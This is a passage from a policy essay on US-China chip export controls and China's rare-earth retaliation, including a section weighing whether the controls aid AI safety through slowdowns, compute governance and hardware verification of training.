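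Repetition can change the result. Let w be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with this one, between 0 and 1. If breaking the truce ends it for good, the government that breaks it gains 2 now and loses 3 in every later round. The truce holds if

3w / (1 − w) ≥ 2, or w ≥ 0.4

A government gives less weight to future losses, which lowers w, if it is impatient, faces an election or expects the truce to collapse anyway. The two-month extension poses a similar problem, because if both sides knew that the truce would end on 10 January, neither would have much to lose by breaking it just before then. The truce survives because each side expects the other to extend it again.

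Building alternatives also makes the truce more fragile, because each country is safer from the other's threats and so less afraid of a fight. If American magnet factories and Chinese chip plants reduced the loss from mutual escalation from 3 to 1, w would have to be at least two thirds for the truce to hold. Clayton and colleagues also warn that countries may insure themselves too much and all lose the gains from trade.

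The two governments' suspended measures return automatically on the same day unless both act. This helps the truce because each government can believe that breaking it will hurt its own side. AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026), written before the extension, warned that the return of the Chinese controls could halt production of goods from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets.

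The truce's main weakness is that violations are hard to identify. An official who approves mineral licences slowly may be short of staff or following orders. AsiaOne reports that rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the 2025 trade war, and quotes Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, saying that the Chinese "won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once". Fulfilling it gradually leaves Beijing with something to withhold if Washington gets tougher. Washington can describe the November rule as enforcement of an old restriction, while Beijing describes it as a new one. When neither side can prove a breach, small reprisals are safer than ending the truce, which may be why Beijing has so far only made threats.

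### Who pays for the mineral restrictions

The April 2025 licensing requirements did the most visible damage. They covered exports to every country, so European and Japanese manufacturers suffered along with American ones. Chinese rules give officials up to 45 working days to decide on an application. By early June, the European car-parts association CLEPA said that officials had approved only about a quarter of the hundreds of applications filed since April, and that several plants and production lines had shut down. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week in May, and Suzuki halted production of its Swift in Japan.

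Rare earth prices outside China also rose steeply. By May 2025 the European price of dysprosium, a heavy rare earth used in magnets, had roughly tripled to about $850 a kilogram, and terbium had gone from under $1,000 to about $3,000. Prices inside China rose much less, because metal that couldn't be exported was still sold there. Chinese mines and refineries therefore earned less than they would have at world prices, while Chinese makers of magnets and electric cars gained an advantage over foreign competitors.

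For a carmaker, the price of magnets matters much less than whether they arrive. An electric car's motor may contain around $100 worth of them, so tripling the price adds only about $200 to the cost of a car. Without them, the factory can't finish the car. If a plant builds 4,500 cars a week and sells them for $45,000 each, closing it for a week delays about $200 million of sales.

Chinese exporters lost little in comparison. In May 2025, the worst month, China exported about 1,240 tonnes of rare-earth magnets, 74 percent less than a year earlier. At roughly $50 a kilogram, the missing 3,500 tonnes would have been worth about $175 million, less than one week's output of that single car plant. Much of the loss was temporary on both sides, since magnet exports had recovered by late summer and a carmaker can make up some lost production with overtime. Cutoffs still appeal to Beijing because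 they cost buyers many times what the seller gives up. Buyers would pay far more than the market price for the last few magnets they need.

Defence suppliers are worse placed than carmakers because their products are what China most wants to restrict. In April 2025 China barred exports of dual-use goods to 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). It has suspended that ban too, but exporters must still apply for a licence to sell to any of these buyers. One F-35 contains more than 400 kilograms of rare-earth materials. Large contractors hold stocks, so the losses have mostly been delays and high prices for small parts makers, and little information about them is public. From January 2027, American law will also bar Chinese magnets from US weapons, so contractors need other suppliers whatever Beijing decides.

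American taxpayers are subsidizing some of those suppliers. In July 2025 the Defense Department guaranteed the mining company MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for the main magnet metals for ten years, almost twice the Chinese price at the time. If the market price is $60, the government pays the other $50. In the long run, such projects also impose the main cost on Chinese exporters, who may never win back the customers they lose.

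China introduced the April licences in response to tariffs, so these losses aren't a direct cost of the chip controls, but those from the gallium, germanium and antimony restrictions are. Germanium cost about $1,000 a kilogram at the start of 2023 and almost $5,000 in September 2025. Shortly before the December 2024 ban, the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete stop to Chinese gallium and germanium exports would reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent. The real loss was probably smaller, because the ban lasted less than a year and traders evaded it by shipping through other countries, much as Nvidia servers reach China through Malaysia. From December 2024 to April 2025, the United States imported about 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, nearly as much as in the three previous years combined.

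Micron said in 2023 that the Chinese ban put a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue at risk, which was perhaps $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year. The later boom in AI memory more than replaced that revenue. The sales figure can't simply be added to the GDP figure, but both are well below the $6 billion to $22 billion in yearly profit that Nvidia's own estimates implied it could lose from the H20 controls.

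The affiliates rule contributed to a costly chip shortage for carmakers. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple, cheap chips, belongs to a Chinese company on the Entity List, so the rule would have covered it automatically. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia on 30 September 2025, saying it feared that production and know-how would move to China. Beijing responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packages most of its chips. Honda stopped a plant in Mexico, cut production in the United States and Canada, and estimated the cost of the shortage at about 150 billion yen ($1 billion). The Dutch minister denied acting on American orders, so only part of this cost is attributable to Washington. The case still shows that an export control can do most of its damage to companies that neither government targeted.

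In November 2026, American companies still had trouble getting enough rare earths, and AsiaOne reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer were pressing Beijing to deliver what it had promised at Busan.

### Chip controls as a bargaining item

Washington has traded away some technology controls, though not the most important ones. After a first tariff truce in May 2025, China was slow to approve magnet exports, and the United States stopped sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted that ban in early July, after talks in London had eased the flow of magnets, and then said that Nvidia could sell the H20 to China again. Bessent described the H20 restriction as a "negotiating chip" in those talks. The tariff dispute thus led the administration to relax chip controls, which allowed China to buy more computing power.

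The affiliates rule is a more formal example of the trade, because BIS suspended it under the truce. By 10 January 2027 the suspension will have lasted 14 months. BIS expected the suspension to save exporters only 245 licence applications in the first year, but this understates the effect the rule would have had. Many exporters would have stopped selling to the affected subsidiaries without applying, as American suppliers did with customers they thought BIS might list next. While the rule is suspended, listed companies can keep buying through subsidiaries that aren't on the list themselves.

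The AI chip thresholds have stayed outside the truce, and the H200 licences look more like commercial policy than a bargain, since Beijing limited the purchases instead of offering a concession in return. The timing of the November 2026 rule also suggests that the administration won't give up every chip control to protect a summit. But the Treasury, whose secretary is one of the chief negotiators with Beijing, directed the writing of that rule. The rule also allows case-by-case licences, which officials could approve more freely after a deal, so it may be a firm restriction or a new item to trade.

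Scott Kennedy of CSIS told Ganglani that the dispute has shifted from tariffs to export controls on both sides. That makes credibility more important, and bargaining affects it in two ways. Some willingness to trade makes the truce possible, because Beijing would have no reason to hold back its minerals if Washington never relaxed a control. But each trade also teaches Beijing that mineral restrictions work. China got the H20 and the design software back within months of restricting magnets, after two and a half years of protests had achieved almost nothing. A Chinese official planning for January would reasonably conclude that restricting magnets is the way to get chip controls loosened.

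Reversals on export controls make American promises less credible, as well as American threats. Washington's changes of mind over the H20 have made Nvidia look unreliable to Chinese buyers. The Dutch and Japanese governments have a similar problem. They restricted their own companies' sales because Washington told them that Chinese chipmaking was a security threat, and they will find it harder to defend those losses at home if the United States trades its own controls for magnets and soybeans. Such a trade would also strengthen Liu and Lee's legal case, because it would cast doubt on whether the controls were imposed for security reasons.

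## Do the controls help or hurt efforts to make AI safe?

People who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe are divided over the chip controls. Some worry most about misuse, such as a terrorist group using a model to design a biological weapon, and others about developers losing control of a system more capable than they are. Supporters of the controls think that denying China chips gives people more time to reduce these dangers, while critics think it intensifies a race that increases them. Many on both sides favour compute governance, the use of control over AI chips to monitor, limit or steer AI development, but they disagree about whether the export controls make it easier to establish or use up the leverage needed to establish it.

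### Time to slow down

A developer that is well ahead can stop to test its models without a rival overtaking it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants American companies to use their lead in roughly this way. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that they must improve their models more slowly and use the time gained wisely. He still opposes a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it also has a commercial interest in the chip controls it supports.

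A lead over China doesn't by itself give an American company more time for safety testing. Suppose the leading American lab is one month ahead of its nearest American rival and five months ahead of the best Chinese lab. It can spend about one month on extra testing before its American rival catches up. If tighter controls extend its lead over China to eight months, it still has only about one month for testing, unless something holds back its American rivals too.

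The controls therefore need a domestic rule to go with them. Amodei proposed principles for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and pacing in general.

Even if such a law bound every American lab, the time available would be short. Chinese models trail American ones by about three months on general tests, or perhaps six to nine in practice, and the controls probably account for one to four of those months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China. Lifland, who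 works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate. He would have the United States resume only if that failed, going as slowly as it could without losing and looking for ways to slow China down.

Nobody knows how long the safety work would take, but past testing gives some idea. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, after a long period of testing and adjustment. GPT-4 was far less capable than today's models.

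### Has anyone spent a lead on caution?

Companies have sometimes delayed a release. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. It released Claude to the public only in 2023, when the gap between its model and others on the market had narrowed. This fits the argument for a lead rather well, since Anthropic held the model back for about as long as its advantage lasted. In April 2026 Anthropic again held back a strong model, limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners.

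These companies delayed releases, but there is little sign that they did what Amodei now proposes and slowed the development of their next models. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses new commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made in September 2026, and Amodei's second essay describes voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken. Yet by November Anthropic had an unreleased model much more capable than its best public one. Two months is too little time to judge the commitments, but so far they are stronger evidence that the companies intend to slow down than that they have done so.

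Governments have a worse record. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that politicians and companies use rivalry with China to justify dropping safeguards at home. In May 2025, for example, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said was needed to avoid losing the race to China. The ban did not become law. In September 2026, President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was treating caution as a threat to the lead, the opposite of what supporters of the safety argument hope for. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes the same case from outside government.

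CSIS describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to build artificial general intelligence will "usher in the hundred-year dynasty". A government that believes this has little reason to pause for safety tests when it is close to building it.

Abiri's criticism applies to deregulation more than to chip controls, though, and a country can have either without the other. In October 2023 the Biden administration tightened the chip rules and, two weeks later, ordered American developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the reporting order in January 2025 but kept most of the chip controls. Abiri also says that leads don't last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because scores bunch together near the top of any test that has become too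 easy, even if the models' abilities still differ.

### Keeping dangerous abilities in fewer hands

Delaying Chinese models could also make the world safer without any American company slowing down. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. If the controls delay such a model by two months, criminals who can't get similar hacking abilities elsewhere must wait too. Software companies can use that time to fix flaws that closed American models have already helped them find.

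Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a similar head start for defenders when a developer delays releasing a model's weights. In a simplified version, companies take four months on average to fix their software, with the same chance of finishing on any day. The share that finish within t months is then

1 − e^(−t/4)

With these invented numbers, a four-month head start protects 63 percent of companies and a six-month one protects 78 percent, so two months of delay would protect another 15 percent.

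Commey's main point is less favourable to the controls. Withholding something delays only those who have no other way to get an equivalent. If a lab has several independent routes to the chips it needs, and each has a fixed chance of succeeding in any short period, its average wait is

1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)

where each λ (lambda) is the average number of successes a year by that route. Suppose a Chinese lab can smuggle chips, rent them abroad or buy from Huawei, and each route alone would take two years on average, so each λ is 0.5. With all three open, the average wait is eight months. Closing one raises it to a year, and closing another raises it to two years. Half-enforced controls may therefore buy very little delay, which is a reason either to enforce them properly or to save the money.

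The groups least able to get around the controls may not be the dangerous ones. A Chinese university group studying AI safety can't rent thousands of chips in Malaysia as ByteDance can, so the controls may delay its work more than ByteDance's. Some evidence also suggests that the controls encouraged Chinese labs to publish their models. If so, the controls gave more people access to dangerous abilities, though somewhat later.

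### Do the controls get in the way of an agreement?

The United States and China have kept talking about AI while Washington has tightened the controls. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, seven months after BIS widened its chip thresholds. Chinese officials protested the restrictions there, and the two sides held no second round under President Biden. In November 2024, however, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory about two weeks later.

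The pattern was similar in 2026. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that their governments held an AI dialogue in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Later that month, the governments agreed to hold further talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese account of the agreement. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the dialogue would also cover methods of testing models.

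Three days after BIS issued its November rule on rented chips, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The export controls haven't stopped China from discussing AI with the United States. Beijing sometimes breaks off security talks over other grievances. In July 2024, it suspended nuclear arms-control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Its willingness to keep discussing AI is therefore stronger evidence that it doesn't see the controls as a reason to stop.

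But neither government has yet accepted a limit that would constrain it much, or one that the other would need to verify. Abiri predicts that rivalry will reduce international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle", and the results so far fit that description. The chip controls may not be the reason. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for coordination on safety. Xi's speech is poor evidence of what China would sign, because he risked little by offering to coordinate with a president who had ruled out global rules. Still, the immediate obstacle to a binding agreement seems to be U.S. opposition to AI regulation more than Chinese anger about the chip controls.

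### One supply chain, three different goals

Compute governance appeals to safety researchers because chips are easier to control than ideas or software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the usual reasons: large training runs use a lot of power in buildings that outsiders can find, governments can deny someone chips, and regulators can measure computation. Governments might use these properties for different purposes, and a rule that serves one purpose can interfere with another.

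| Goal | Whom the rule covers | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deny China computing power | Buyers with a Chinese owner or location | Few other suppliers, and allies that cooperate |
| License all large users | Every large developer, including American ones | Honest records of computation and customers |
| Verify a treaty | All signatories | China's consent, and checks that each side trusts |

The existing controls serve the first goal. They put no limit on what OpenAI or Google does with a million chips in Texas, so they can't prevent an accident there. But parts of them would carry over to a general licence. The November 2026 rule already requires data-centre operators to know who their customers are and to count the chips they use, with a threshold equivalent to about 760 H100s. A general licence could use the same count without the nationality test.

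It would also need to define how much computation is risky, which is getting harder. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise that threshold to 10²⁶, but warns that better algorithms keep lowering the computation a capable model needs. According to Anthropic, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 would have fallen below even the higher threshold. Developers can also split training into smaller jobs. One analysis Ansari cites found that a company could have trained BLOOM, a large model from 2022, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. Regulators would have to add up jobs across cloud companies to detect this.

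A treaty conflicts more directly with denying China chips. Verification starts with a list of who owns which chips, and people who bought smuggled chips don't want to be on it. China would probably need an amnesty for smuggled chips before it could declare how many chips it really has.

A treaty's terms matter as much as the checks on compliance. A freeze on each country's total computing power would preserve America's severalfold lead, so China would have little reason to accept it. China might welcome an equal limit on the size of any training run, because it would constrain the leader first. The chip controls could help with either deal by giving Washington something to relax in return, though Washington has already taught Beijing that it can get them relaxed by restricting magnet exports.

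### Can hardware verify a promise?

Ansari assessed 20 proposed mechanisms and rated how ready each was in April 2026. The table gives the most relevant ones.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Usable now | Needs many inspectors and isn't continuous |
| Monitoring power use | Usable now, roughly | Can't tell AI from other heavy computing |
| Checking chips' locations | Near-term | Doesn't show what a chip is doing |
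| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Proving how a model was trained | Needs research | Methods not yet provably secure |
| Requiring several governments to approve a run | Speculative | No prototype or agreed rules |

Outside monitoring works best when data centre operators aren't trying to hide what they are doing. Software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar signals, but the data centres were cooperating. Even that rate would produce many false alarms. If 10 of every 1,000 large computing jobs were forbidden training runs, software that was 95 percent accurate on both forbidden and permitted jobs would flag about 9 of the 10 forbidden runs and about 50 permitted jobs.

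CSIS suggests that China could hide a large cluster in an industrial site such as an aluminium smelter. A smelter producing 500,000 tonnes a year uses about 800 megawatts, while 100,000 H100s need roughly 130, so satellite images and electricity bills might not reveal the cluster.

Meters on the chips themselves would be harder to fool. In one design, thousands of small security blocks on the chip each hold an allowance of computation, which falls as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls until a regulator sends a new signed licence. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use only half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that each block will need more than 40,000 once engineers add protection against someone reading the secret keys from the chip's power use.

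An alternative is to seal the AI chip in an enclosure with one separate processor, which monitors everything that goes in and out. The processor can destroy its own keys if anyone opens the enclosure. This design is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. A cheaper option is to adapt the counters that the H100 already has. Engineers added those to find faults, and an owner can reach them through the chip's own software, so they are a poor defence against cheating.

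Inspectors can't tell what operations were for just by counting them. A developer could provide more evidence by saving copies of its model at intervals during training and recording a digital fingerprint of each. Inspectors would then rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and check that the results matched. They would have to do this without learning the developer's secrets, perhaps in a small data centre that both sides trusted.

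A verification system doesn't have to be impossible to break. Ansari compares it to nuclear inspection, which aims to ensure that cheating leaves evidence. A government laboratory could probably defeat the meter on a single chip, but defeating tens of thousands one at a time would be impractical. The greater danger is that a government secretly changes the design or the factory process, weakening every chip at once.

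Because of that danger, a treaty would have to cover Chinese chips as well as American ones. Chinese-designed chips provide about 2 million of the 4.6 million H100 equivalents available to Chinese developers, and smuggled chips provide about 1.1 million. BIS cannot attach conditions to either group. Huawei would have to build in the same meters, and American inspectors would need to take sample chips apart. China would ask the same of Nvidia. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, after American politicians had proposed adding location tracking to exported chips. Designs that anyone can inspect would help, but both governments would still worry about whether the factories had followed them.

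Meters may also come too late. Ansari cites an estimate that they need 18 months to four years of development, then four more years to spread widely. If work had begun in April 2026, they would be in general use between late 2031 and 2034. A few governments could insist on meters while chipmaking is concentrated, but Ansari guesses that this concentration could weaken by about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one. If the controls push China towards self-sufficiency sooner, they leave less time to introduce meters.

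This is the best safety argument against the controls, but it applies more to rules imposed on China than to rules it agrees to. The United States and the Soviet Union had separate weapons industries, and neither controlled a supply the other needed, yet in 1987 they signed a treaty with on-site inspections. A self-sufficient China could sign one too. But the United States and its allies could no longer make China accept meters as a condition of buying chips, or cut off supplies if it broke its word.

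### When is delay worth its price?

A control on safety grounds is worth keeping if

months of delay × value of a month × chance the time is used well > economic cost + retaliation + lost future leverage

The answer depends heavily on when the decisive period comes, when AI becomes so capable that a few months matter a great deal. The figures below are invented, except that $15 billion a year for economic cost and retaliation is in the range of Nvidia's estimates of lost H20 sales. The true cost has probably been lower during the chip shortage.

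| | Decisive period in 2 years | Decisive period in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Months of delay by then | 3 | 1 |
| Chance the time is used well | 30% | 30% |
| Economic cost and retaliation | $30bn | $225bn |
| Lost future leverage | $10bn | $100bn |
| Value a month must have | $44bn | $1,083bn |

In the short case, Americans and their allies bear the costs for only two years, and China has little time to build its own chip industry. In the long case, the costs last fifteen years, the delay shrinks as Chinese chips improve, and the lost leverage would have been useful for longer. A month of delay must therefore be worth about 24 times as much in the long case to justify the same policy.

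World output is about $120 trillion a year. If a catastrophe would cost one year's output, a well-used month has to cut its probability by about 0.04 percentage points in the short case, and 0.9 in the long case, to be worth its cost. Someone who believes careful testing greatly reduces a serious risk would easily accept the short-case figure, but the long-case figure is much harder to defend.

The assumption that the delay shrinks over time may be wrong. CSIS expects it to grow, because China can already gather enough chips for one leading lab but would struggle if a single model needed millions of them by 2030. If the delay in the long case grew to six months, the break-even value would fall to about $180 billion.

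The rule also overstates the benefit of the controls because it counts badly used time as having no effect, but American labs may do harm if they spend the extra months racing. If the chance of good use is 30 percent, the controls make the world less safe overall when a month of racing does more than 43 percent as much harm as a month of caution does good.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman asked in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence or plateau for a long time. UDLAP Observatorio Global's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises two further questions from their article: whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on spreading AI through its economy. The answer to the first question mostly determines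 how much each month of delay is worth. If breakthroughs are easy to copy, the controls cause fewer months of delay. If China isn't racing, restricting its chips prevents less danger but still costs the same.

Sullivan and Feldman would tighten controls throughout the supply chain "to the limits of enforceability" if superintelligence were achievable and hard to copy, and China were racing to build it. Brookings opposed strict controls in February 2026 because it judged that AI progress had plateaued, so American firms would lose a huge market for little benefit. That judgment has not held up, as AI has advanced very quickly since the summer. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, reports that many leaders of AI labs think superintelligence is possible within three to five years.

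Faster AI progress makes each month of lead over China more valuable, but chip controls probably gain fewer months. Much of the progress has come from better algorithms, which spread more easily than chips. If superintelligence comes by 2031, there would also be no time to develop meters, so any agreement would have to rely on inspectors, power records and lists of chips.

### Who should pay for a safety control?

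If the controls protect everyone from a catastrophe, there is a good case for sharing their cost widely, but at present it falls unevenly. South-East Asian data-centre operators had no part in the decision and may lose heavily, while some suppliers of listed Chinese firms cut jobs. American AI labs gain because they face weaker Chinese competition and can buy chips that Chinese companies would have bought.

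A levy on large purchases of AI chips would move some of the cost to the companies that benefit and create much of the risk. A levy of 1% on Nvidia's current sales would raise about $4.6 billion a year, nearly 15 times the budget the White House requested for BIS in 2025. Nvidia might bear part of the levy by lowering its prices, but the money could fund enforcement and help the firms the controls hurt most.

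Compensation might also make the controls last longer by weakening opposition to them. Nvidia, for example, lobbied for months before the government decided to license the H200. But a payment for this year's lost sales wouldn't address Jensen Huang's main complaint, that American companies will lose the Chinese market for good. Voters would also wonder why they should compensate a company whose profits are rising rapidly.

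The grain embargo of 1980 is a discouraging precedent. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter stopped most American grain sales to it, and his government took over exporters' contracts and bought grain to support prices. Many farmers opposed the embargo anyway, and the payments did not stop Argentina from selling the Soviet Union more grain. President Reagan lifted the embargo after 15 months.

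Compensation is more likely to work when the recipient could break the embargo. The Netherlands and Japan can decide to sell China more chipmaking tools, so American spending on Dutch and Japanese machines for new US factories might keep them in the embargo. Giving companies like Nvidia advance notice of new rules would be cheaper than compensating them. Notice could have spared Nvidia much of its $4.5 billion loss on the H20 chip, but it would also have given Chinese buyers time to stock up.
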